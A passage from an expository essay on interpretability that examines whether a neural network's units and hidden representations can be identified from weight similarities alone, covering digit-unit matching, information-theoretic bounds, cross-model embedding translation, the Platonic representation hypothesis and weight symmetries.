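An example with three units shows how the matching works. Suppose that in the reference, the similarity is 0.6 for the digits 4 and 9, which look alike, 0.1 for 1 and 4, and −0.2 for 1 and 9. A new network has units A, B and C for the same digits, in unknown order, with similarities of 0.5 for A and B, −0.1 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C.

For each of the six possible assignments, we subtract the reference similarity from the new network's similarity for every pair, square the differences and add them up. If A is 9, B is 4 and C is 1, the pair A–B corresponds to 9–4, and its squared difference is (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01.

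| A | B | C | A–B | A–C | B–C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first assignment wins clearly, although none of the new network's similarities equals its counterpart in the reference. (Lässig's distance, the Frobenius norm, counts every pair twice and takes the square root of the total, which does not affect the ranking.)

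Now suppose that 1 has a similarity of 0 to both other digits. The first two assignments then both have a sum of 0.06. C is still the 1, but the other two digits could be assigned to A and B in either order, and more precise measurements would not help. Labelling the corners of a triangle from the lengths of its sides is similar. If all three lengths differ, every corner is identifiable, but in an isosceles triangle two corners can be swapped. One bit of ambiguity remains for A, one for B and none for C, an average of 0.67 bits per unit, down from log₂ 3, or 1.58.

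### What the matching found

| Training | Geometric matching | Learned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10–12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% |
| With dropout | 100% | about 75% |

The figures are the share of output units that each method identified correctly. Guessing would get 10%. (For matching on untrained networks, Lässig gives 10% in one place and 12% in another.)

Only ten dropout networks were tested, so even if matching failed on one such network in ten, it would still succeed on all ten about 35% of the time. The 38% average for standard training has a standard deviation of 44 percentage points across networks. That is nearly the largest possible for that average, so matching must have identified almost every unit in some networks and hardly any in others.

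The learned decoder did much worse when it received only the chosen unit's nine similarities to the other units, without the similarities among those other units. With only two output units there is just one similarity, so the decoder could do no better than chance, and it was right 50% of the time.

Matching also worked across architectures. For example, a reference from networks with one hidden layer of 100 units worked on networks with two layers of 25. The pattern of similarities therefore seems to come mostly from the digits rather than the details of the network.

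Lässig suggests that dropout helps because an output unit can't depend on a few hidden units that may be switched off. It has to spread its weights over many, so digits that share visual features end up with similar weights. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. They also can't show that a standard network is ambiguous in itself, because matching fails whenever a network differs from the reference, even if its own ten units are easy to tell apart. Consistent with this, an appendix to the paper shows that decoding worked better for the kinds of network whose output weights agreed more from one training run to the next. Decoding accuracy partly measures how consistently training produces the same structure across many networks, which is not a property of any single network.

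Longer training might change the result considerably. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers on seven datasets, including MNIST, well past the point where the networks labelled almost every training image correctly. The weight vectors of the different classes became closer to equal in length, and the angles between them became closer to equal. With *K* classes, the cosine between each pair of vectors approached −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.11 for ten digits. If all 45 pairwise similarities were exactly equal, every assignment would fit equally well, and the ambiguity would return to its maximum of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

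Papyan and colleagues trained on MNIST for 350 passes through the images, while Lässig used two. A digit network could therefore become harder to read as it gets better at its task. But the cosines only approach equality, and the small differences between them may still be consistent from network to network. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) found similar small differences in activations. Its networks learned to sort CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into five broader groups. The last layer's activations formed five clusters, as expected, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. Running Lässig's matching on networks trained for longer would show whether the output weights also keep such differences.

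### From accuracy to bits

An accuracy is not yet an amount of ambiguity. Lässig converts one into the other with an "ambiguity reduction score", the share of the initial uncertainty that the representation removes:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining uncertainty}}{\text{initial uncertainty}}$$

For ten equally likely digits, the initial uncertainty is 3.32 bits. Fano's inequality, a theorem of information theory, gives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. It is usually used to prove that every possible method must make errors when the data contain too little information (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019, *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*). Lässig uses it in reverse, to show that if a method makes few errors, the data must contain a good deal of information.

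The limit is not hard to derive. Suppose we have the program's guess and want the true digit. It is enough to learn whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other nine digits is correct. Let *e* be the error rate. The answer to the yes-or-no question is worth

$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits on average. Choosing among nine digits takes at most log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and we need to do it only in a fraction *e* of cases. The program computed its guess from the weights, so someone with the weights is at least as well off as someone with only the guess. Therefore

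$$\text{remaining uncertainty} \le h(e) + e\log_2 9$$

With standard training, matching was right 38.3% of the time, so the error rate *e* is 0.617. Then *h*(*e*) is 0.960 and *e* log₂ 9 is 1.956, which add up to 2.916 bits. The score is therefore at least 1 − 2.916/3.322 = 0.122. For dropout networks the error rate was zero, so the score is 1.

The 0.122 is a rough figure. An average over ten networks with a spread of 44 points has a standard error of about 14 points, and shifting the accuracy by that much up or down changes the score to 0.24 or 0.04. The limit is also loose when networks differ as much as these seem to. If three networks in ten were perfectly readable and seven not at all, the average accuracy would be 37%, but someone who could tell the two kinds apart by their weights would have removed 30% of the uncertainty, not 12%.

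The same formula casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Lässig varied the number of output units in the matrix and found that the learned decoder did better relative to chance as the number grew, reaching 7.36 times chance with ten units. The paper takes this as evidence that richer relational structures reduce ambiguity. But the highest possible ratio also grows, from 2 with two units to 10 with ten. The decoder's accuracy was 79.1% with five units and 73.6% with ten, and Fano's inequality gives both a score of about 0.50. More units remove more bits because there are more to remove, but the guaranteed share hardly changes between five and ten units.

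### Where is this pixel?

Lässig also tried to read the input layer. Each of the 784 input units corresponds to one pixel and has 50 outgoing weights, so one can compute the cosine similarity between any two units' weights. There are too many orderings of 784 units to try them all, so Lässig used the learned decoder to predict how far each unit's pixel is from the centre of the image.

*R*² is the share of the variation in distance that the decoder's predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a decoder that always predicts the average. The decoder reached an *R*² of 0.844 on standard networks, 0.695 on dropout networks and about zero on untrained ones. Distances on the 28-by-28 grid have a standard deviation of about 4 pixels, so the typical error is about 1.6 pixels for standard networks and 2.2 for dropout networks. Dropout helped a great deal with the output units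 but makes the results worse here, and Lässig does not know why.

Distance from the centre is only part of a pixel's position, though the paper describes this as decoding spatial position. At least four pixels share any given distance, and usually eight or more do. Even knowing the distance exactly would leave two or three bits of the position undetermined and would not distinguish left from right or top from bottom.

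Part of the success may also have a simpler explanation. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, and pixels near the border are blank in almost every picture. The training rule shown earlier multiplies each weight change by the input, so if blank pixels count as zero, the border pixels' weights stay close to their random starting values. Weights in the middle change a lot, and neighbouring pixels end up with similar ones. A decoder could estimate distance fairly well just by separating the weights that changed during training from those that barely changed. It would then have recovered where people put ink, which is a weaker fact about the data than the layout of the grid. Images with detail all the way to the edges would make a better test.

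The ambiguity scores for this task, 0.654 and 0.419, have a more basic problem. Distance is a continuous quantity, so its uncertainty has to be measured by differential entropy, which depends on the unit of measurement. Assuming bell-shaped distributions with standard deviation σ, Lässig's formula amounts to

$$\text{score} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)}$$

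with σ set to 1 (here *e* is the constant 2.718, not the error rate). For an *R*² of 0.844, the upper half is 1.34 bits in any unit. The lower half is 2.05 bits when σ is 1, and the score is 0.65. Measured in pixels, σ is about 4, the lower half becomes 4.04 bits, and the score falls to 0.33. Measured in widths of the image, the lower half is negative and the score is about −1.7. Even with σ fixed at 1, an *R*² of 0.95 would give a score of 1.06, or more than all of the uncertainty.

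The 0.654 is therefore not a fraction of anything, and Lässig's statement that the network removes at least 65.4% of the uncertainty does not hold. The 1.34 bits are a more sensible figure, to the extent that the assumption of a bell-shaped distribution is right. Dividing the distances into a fixed number of rings and counting correct answers would give a true fraction, as with the digits.

### Where the labels come from

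All of these results depend on networks whose labels were already known. The reference matrix came from five such networks, and the learned decoder trained on 8,000 labelled examples. Lässig acknowledges that the experiments therefore measure *H*(*I*|*R*,*C*) and not *H*(*I*|*R*). *C* is the context, which includes the facts that the numbers are weights of a neural network, that the network learned MNIST, and that the answer must be one of ten digits.

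Lässig argues that this limitation is practical, not fundamental, because a decoder can work out some of the context from the weights. In one test, a decoder distinguished networks trained on MNIST from networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. Since matching also works across architectures, Lässig expects that a universal decoder trained on very diverse networks could come close to measuring *H*(*I*|*R*) itself.

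It seems too hopeful to conclude that the weights alone reveal a unit's meaning. The decoder chose between only two datasets, which gives at most one bit of information, and it had labelled examples of both. A universal decoder would need many more labelled networks, and therefore more context beyond the weights. It would also fail on the two offices, because it would identify a unit for "seven" in both networks, even though one of them reads foreign letters.

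In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, but no labelled networks. The model had no tools, could not run the networks and was not given the names of datasets or classes. It correctly identified two networks as trained on CIFAR-10, with 90% and 92% confidence. It also found that the output weights fall into two groups, one for outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and another for the remaining six. In the dataset's usual order, these are the vehicles and the animals.

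Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The model found the new grouping but was wrong about every pair of classes it went on to interpret. It had apparently taken the names from its memory of the usual order, in which output 2 is "bird", although in this network output 2 was "airplane". The model also seems to have relied largely on memory to name the dataset. It answered "CIFAR-10" for three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and gave the same answer as a best guess, with 45% confidence, when Ahmed had scrambled the weights. For a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it gave the training data as CIFAR-10's animal photographs.

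These results mostly come from single runs with one model, so they do not prove that better readers would fail. Ahmed was responding to a more favourable report by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play. But the prompt in that test explained what each input channel represented, such as obstacles or rewards. The relabelling experiment is more informative here because it separates grouping from naming, which usually go together. The grouping was in the weights and survived the change, but the names came out wrong because the weights did not contain them.

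Labelled networks are also routinely used in weight space learning, the field that treats collections of trained models as data, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) reviews. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the weights of a single layer to predict which classes an image model had been trained on. Accuracy was 97.33% for a family of ResNet models and 79.11% for a family of DINO models. These networks are far larger than Lässig's, but the models in each family all started from the same pretrained weights, and the method subtracts a shared reference so that only the differences remain. The decoder needs labelled models, although it can go somewhat beyond them. On add-ons for the image generator Stable Diffusion, it was 98.48% accurate for classes not used to fit it. It also describes a model's training data rather than what any one unit stands for.

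### Discovered or imposed?

One could object that the matching program and the transformer are simply outside decoders, like the software that opens a JPEG. Lässig replies that they "discover structure rather than impose it". On this view, the decoders pick up patterns already in the networks, and these patterns also appear in networks the decoders have never processed.

A decoder's success on new networks is not enough to show that their representations are intrinsic. A program trained on enough JPEG files paired with their pictures could learn the format and open new files, yet the files would still be extrinsic representations. The better argument for Lässig is based on why the examples resemble one another. JPEG files do so because programmers agreed on a format. A thousand networks with different random starting weights give 4 and 9 similar weights without any such agreement, because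 the digits look alike and training responds to that. The same decoders recovered nothing from untrained networks, which supports this explanation.

The reply therefore holds for the pattern of similarities, but not for the names. If someone swapped the labels "two" and "seven" in all five reference networks, matching would work exactly as well as before, but it would label every unit for sevens "two". The weights determine which units correspond across networks, at least after dropout training, but the information that certain matched units relate to the number seven comes from the person who labelled the reference networks.

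Input and output units are also the easiest to check, because a proposed meaning can be compared with a correct answer. A hidden unit has no such answer, and another network may not contain a unit with the same role to match it to.

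## Can the representations of two networks be matched by structure alone?

Hidden units often have different roles in different networks, so matching them one by one tends to fail. But if two networks' activation vectors have the same pattern of similarities, someone who understands one network could use that pattern to read the other. This is hard to do without examples already known to correspond.

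### Matching with shared examples

With such examples, matching is fairly easy. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of *K* other inputs, the anchors. If *x* is a network's vector for the input and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are its vectors for the anchors, the relative representation is

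$$r = [\cos(x, a_1), \dots, \cos(x, a_K)]$$

Suppose one network has its anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new input at (0.6, 0.8). A second network has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, with the anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input at (−0.8, 0.6). The raw vectors differ, but *r* is (0.6, 0.8) in both networks. A decoder trained on relative representations from the first network can therefore work with the second without further training. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), this also works across languages if the anchors are parallel, such as sentences and their translations.

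Someone still has to know which vector in each network belongs to which anchor. Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of colour networks had the same limitation.

### Searching without examples

Without anchors, all that remains is two tables of similarities with their rows in unrelated orders. Let *X*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of items *i* and *j* in the first system, and *Y*ᵢⱼ the similarity of items *i* and *j* in the second. The task is to find the reordering π that makes the tables agree best:

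$$\min_\pi \sum_{i,j} \ell\left(X_{ij},\, Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)$$

Here ℓ is a penalty for disagreement, such as the squared difference. Lässig solved this problem for ten output units, using their weights.

Trying every ordering works for ten items but soon becomes impractical. Twenty items have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, which would take 77 years to check at a billion per second. The problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case. Faster methods improve a first guess step by step, but they can get stuck at a poor ordering that no small change improves.

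Even a perfect search may find several matchings that fit equally well. Suppose the items are a cat, a dog, a car and a truck. Cat and dog have a similarity of 0.8, as do car and truck, and every other pair has 0.2. Eight of the 24 possible labellings then fit equally well, because we can swap the cat with the dog, the car with the truck, and the animals with the vehicles. If the similarity of car and truck is 0.9 instead, we can no longer swap the animals with the vehicles, and four labellings remain. But ruling out the other four depends on a difference of 0.1, so if the two networks' similarities differ by about that much anyway, a wrong labelling can easily fit better than the right one.

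Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match vision models to language models in this way. They averaged each vision model's vectors over the pictures in a class, such as "cat", and each language model's vectors over several descriptions of the class. With only ten classes, they could check every possible pairing between the two sets of class vectors. The best vision model was DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions. It reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, a collection with the same ten classes, compared with 10% expected by chance.

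The search for the best ordering has to be nearly perfect. In one ten-class test, the best ordering had a mismatch of 0.32 and matched every class correctly, while random orderings averaged 1.81. A standard approximate method reached 0.55 but matched only 38% of the classes correctly.

Schnaus and colleagues developed a better search method for larger problems and applied it to subsets of two 100-class collections. It accurately matched some sets of up to about 40 classes. However, they had selected the classes on which the two models' similarities agreed best under the correct pairing, which someone without the pairing could not have done.

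Even the ten-class test used labels to sort the pictures into classes before averaging. Schnaus and colleagues also tried replacing the labels with a program that groups similar pictures. The best combination of models classified 51% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. This is probably the fairest figure for blind matching between pictures and words, although they still had to supply the ten words.

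### Translating between text models

The representations of two text models are easier to match. A text embedding is a vector that a model computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine an outsider who has a database of embeddings but not the texts or the model that embedded them. The outsider knows only roughly what the texts are, for example that they are in English, but can freely use a different embedding model.

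Their program, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from the unknown model's space into the known model's space. They trained it on a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts, so the training data contained no pairs of vectors for the same text. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and training penalizes the translator when the second network succeeds. Training also penalizes the translator if a vector translated to the other space and back does not return to its starting point.

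A translator could satisfy both conditions while giving every text the vector of some other text. Training therefore also penalizes changes in the similarities among vectors during translation. When Jha and colleagues removed this penalty, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero. Removing the return-trip penalty also reduced accuracy to zero, so preserving similarities was necessary but not enough.

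Accuracy is the share of translated vectors that were closer to the correct text's vector than to any of the other 8,191 in a batch. The table shows four of the translations. GTR, Granite, E5 and GTE are text models, while CLIP learned from pictures and captions together.

| Translation | Correct text came first | Average rank of correct text |
|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | 99% | 1.0 |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 2.6 |
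| CLIP to Granite | 72% | 4.5 |
| GTE to CLIP | 0% | 3,233 |

Guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. Some of the text models start from the same base network, and their vectors were already 99–100% accurate without translation, so these pairs are a very weak test of vec2vec. For text models with different base networks, untranslated vectors did no better than guessing, while vec2vec was 82–100% accurate.

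Jha and colleagues also tried to pair up the vectors directly with standard matching algorithms. This should have been easier, because the algorithms received both models' vectors for the same texts. But when the models had different base networks, the algorithms got almost no pairs right. Finding the structure the models shared took a trained translator and a lot of data. Given a million vectors from one model, vec2vec was 1% accurate with 10,000 vectors from the other and 81% accurate with 50,000. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

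The translations are less reliable on text unlike the training data. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia passages, then tested it on medical records. For pairs of text models with different base networks, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60%.

Once the vectors are in the known model's space, the outsider can use any tool that works there. Jha and colleagues ran a program that reconstructs text from embeddings on 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pair of models, a language model acting as judge found that the reconstructions revealed information from 80% of the emails, including names, dates and lunch orders. The outsider can read the stolen vectors because anyone can give the known model a text and see which vector it produces. If both models were unknown, their vectors could be translated just as well, but nobody could read them.

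### How much structure do networks share?

Vec2vec relies on a strong form of an idea from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), published a year earlier. The paper suggests that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its title refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world.

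Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with an idealized argument. Suppose a network learns to give two observations a high similarity if they tend to occur close together in time. For observations *a* and *b*, the similarity then approaches, up to a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If *a* and *b* each occur in 10% of moments, they should coincide in 1% by chance. If they coincide in 4%, their pointwise mutual information is log 4. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, any two pictures coincide as often as their captions do, so a vision network and a language network learn the same similarities.

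*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends this kind of result to networks that learn by predicting one vector from another. If both kinds of data depict the same world and the training pairs link the same states of it, the two solutions differ only by a rotation. Real data do not meet these conditions. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in free speech is hard to convey in an image.

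"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures convergence using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, it finds the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counts how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. The score is the average overlap divided by ten, so unrelated models get about 0.01. Better language models generally scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Because the calculation requires the correct pairing of captions and pictures, it can show that the two models share structure, but not that anyone could use that structure to match them without knowing the pairs.

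Several groups re-tested the hypothesis in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two effects that can inflate similarity scores between large models. Longer vectors raise the scores of many similarity measures even when the vectors are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and counting only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, not on the overall arrangement.

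*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore joins all the items in each model with the shortest possible tree of links and counts the links that two models share. This global measure also rises with model ability. Agreement weakens at both scales when distances must also match. The networks' representations thus seem more alike in which items belong together than in how far apart the items are. This could be one reason blind matching is difficult, since the method of Schnaus and colleagues compares distances.

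A more damaging criticism is that the test was too small. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car only because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items. With that many items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between a vision model's and a language model's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For two vision models or two language models it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the fall. Agreement between vision and language models did hold up when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details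 differently.

They also found that the newest language models no longer align better with vision as they improve on reasoning tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes much of this to poor captions. The correlation between language models' general knowledge and their alignment with vision was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 for careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a program cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. This is a good reply to the finding about the trend, but the tests again used 1,024 items, so they do not address the criticism about fine detail.

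The re-tests fit the matching results well. Two text models agree in detail, which helps explain how vec2vec can pick out one text among thousands. Vision and language models agree mainly on broad categories, which is enough to match ten classes but not arbitrary larger sets.

They also suggest how much a translation may leave out. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, the language models' vectors had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, but about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement with vision. Features outside the shared part have no counterpart in the other network. The translator still outputs a vector for every input, so an output does not show that such a feature was preserved. Even a perfect match would not establish what the vectors are about, as the example of the two offices showed.

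### A map from spikes alone

An earlier case from neuroscience had no second network to match. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. Researchers normally find these fields by tracking the animal while recording the cell. Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, asked what someone could learn from the spikes without knowing the fields or the animal's position.

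Cells that fire within the same quarter of a second probably have overlapping fields. Suppose cell A sometimes fires with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, but A never fires with C and B never fires with D. Their fields then form a ring. If the fields have no dents and together cover everywhere the animal goes, the middle of the ring must be a hole in the floor or an obstacle. If three cells fire together, their fields share an area, so there is no gap between them.

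Curto and Itskov tested this on simulated rats in square boxes with zero to four holes. They used 70 place cells for each box and repeated the test with 300 random arrangements of place fields. The method was nearly always right when there was little noise, and still right more than half the time when 10% of the spikes occurred at random moments. They also estimated distances within the box from how many cells two groups shared. With 120 to 140 cells, the average error in the reconstructed map was about 3% of the box's width.

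The map has no scale, and Curto and Itskov had to align it with the real box before comparing the two. The method also needs outside knowledge, so they assumed that the fields are round and similar in size, and used simulated fields to work out how overlap relates to distance. *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex*, a later review of such methods, similarly notes that the pattern of overlaps gives the layout of the environment, but that recovering its geometry requires information about the size of the fields.

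Curto and Itskov also mixed cells from different boxes and ran the same analysis. Every mixture produced a structure that no flat floor could have. Spikes alone can therefore rule out that a group of cells maps a single flat room, but they cannot confirm it, because cells that responded to overlapping ranges of a tone's pitch and loudness could produce the same pattern as cells that respond to places.

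## Does a network's behaviour determine its hidden representation?

The two offices trained identical networks that dealt with different things. Conversely, two networks can give the same output for every input and have very different hidden layers. Matching networks by their similarity matrices can therefore fail even when the networks behave alike, because they may have no common structure to match.

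### Changing the weights but not the output

A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves a network's input-output behaviour the same. The simplest one reorders the hidden units and moves their incoming and outgoing weights with them. The digit network's 50 hidden units can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, all with the same outputs. Reordering leaves the cosines between hidden vectors unchanged, as it did for Lässig's output weights.

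Rescaling hidden units does change the cosines between hidden vectors. Suppose the units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace every negative sum with zero. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the effect on the output. If two images produce the hidden vectors (1, 3) and (3, 1), their cosine is 0.6. Rescaling the first unit changes the vectors to (10, 3) and (30, 1), which raises their cosine to 0.97.

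Rescaling the hidden units changes the cosines between the output units' weights, which Lässig used to identify digits. Enough rescaling could probably make the matching fail on a perfectly readable dropout network, while the network still classified every image as before. The regularity Lässig found must therefore come partly from how training sets the weights, not only from the task of recognizing digits.

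Linear networks, which leave out the function *f*, allow many more changes. Their output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, so they can only compute weighted sums, but this makes them simple enough to analyse exactly. Take any square matrix *Q* that has an inverse, replace *W*₁ by *QW*₁, and replace *W*₂ by *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

For example, let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

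The first layer copies the two inputs and the second adds them, so the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂. After the change, the first layer is *Q*, so the first hidden unit outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the second outputs *x*₂. The new second layer is *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ = (1 0), which passes on the first hidden unit's value and gives the second a weight of zero, so the output is still *x*₁ + *x*₂.

| Input | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after | Output |
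|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The dot product of the two hidden vectors was 0 and is now 1. If we put another number *c* in the upper right corner of *Q*, the dot product becomes *c*. This similarity can therefore take any value while the network's behaviour stays the same.

### Which solutions fix the similarities

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) identifies every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error on a task. The results hold however the weights were found, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output. The paper distinguishes four classes of these solutions, three of which also minimise the sum of squares of something else.

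| Class | What else is minimal | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The product *W*₂*W*₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | The hidden activations and *W*₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | *W*₁ and *W*₂ | Fixed by the training data |

Braun and colleagues showed how freely hidden representations can vary within the first two classes, using a task with 16 items, such as a pea, each with a random input vector. The network had to output each item's place in a hierarchy, so for a pea it had to indicate that it is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. They found weights that solve the task and also make the table of hidden activations show an elephant when displayed as a picture.

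The first layer can send 16 random input vectors to almost any 16 points, and the second layer can map those points to any 16 targets as long as none of the points is a weighted sum of the others. The similarity matrix of the elephant has structure, but none of it is related to peas or plants. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-agnostic.

In the last two classes, the hidden vectors can rotate or flip together, but the similarities between them stay the same. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. In minimum representation-norm solutions, the hidden vectors of two items were more similar the closer the items were in the hierarchy. In minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarities reflected both the hierarchy and the input vectors. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different similarity matrices, even when each network's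 class fixes its matrix.

### Noise in the weights and noise in the input

A network can perform a task even when its hidden representation has a shape unrelated to the task, such as an elephant, so it is strange that brains and trained networks so often have representations that follow the task's structure. Braun and colleagues found that such representations are more robust to parameter noise, meaning small random errors in the weights, which could explain why they are common.

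An error in a second-layer weight changes the output by the error times the activation that the weight multiplies, so large activations make it worse. An error in the first layer reaches the output through the second layer's weights, so large weights there make it worse too. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the average training error rises in proportion to

$$\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$$

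plus a constant. Here *X* is the table of all training inputs, and each term is a sum of squared entries. This is exactly what minimum representation-norm solutions minimize.

The adding network shows why this fixes the similarities. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its training inputs, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 for the original weights and 3 + 1 = 4 after the change by *Q*. The smallest possible sum is 2√2, or about 2.83. The network reaches it, for example, when the first hidden unit has two incoming weights of 0.84 and an outgoing weight of 1.19, and all the second unit's weights are zero. Both inputs then produce the hidden vector (0.84, 0). Other solutions with the smallest sum can point this vector in any direction, but it must be the same vector for both inputs. Because both inputs have the same output, a hidden layer that represents them differently uses larger numbers than it needs, and noise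 in the weights changes the output more.

Input noise, by contrast, passes through both layers, so its effect on the output depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁, which is (1 1) in all three versions of the network. Errors on new data also depend only on this product. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to input noise are the least-squares ones, whose hidden layers are almost unconstrained. They also prove that a network can achieve the best possible performance on a second dataset with task-agnostic representations.

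Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with a small weight norm. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to have a similar effect. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures could explain why separate systems develop similar representations. If so, the convergence that Huh and colleagues attribute to a shared reality also depends on how people train networks.

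Braun and colleagues took random walks through each class of solution and compared the hidden layers of the resulting networks. How well linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended mainly on the class of solution and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. When the comparison included task-agnostic networks, the correlation between similarity matrices varied unpredictably during the walk, even though each network's function stayed the same. High similarity between hidden layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function, unless something is known about the class of solution.

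No one has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues studied such networks by simulation. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on the MNIST digits, then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every training image. This condition is looser than in the linear case, since the ten output values could change as long as the same output stayed largest.

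Starting from eight trained networks, they also made three kinds of change that preserve the outputs exactly. They rescaled units, duplicated units while halving their outgoing weights, and added units with random incoming weights and no outgoing ones. All three made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averages out over the copies. Input noise hurt only a fourth kind of network, in which they had altered the weights for patterns of pixels that never occur in the training images. None of the changes raised the test error when there was almost no noise. The simulations agree with the linear theory, but they cover only a few changes, not the full range of solutions.

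Adding a unit with no outgoing weights is a rather trivial way to change a representation. The unit affects nothing, so a theory of content based on use would not count it as representing anything. Anyone who can inspect the weights will notice it at once, but someone who only records activations will not.

### One skull, two networks

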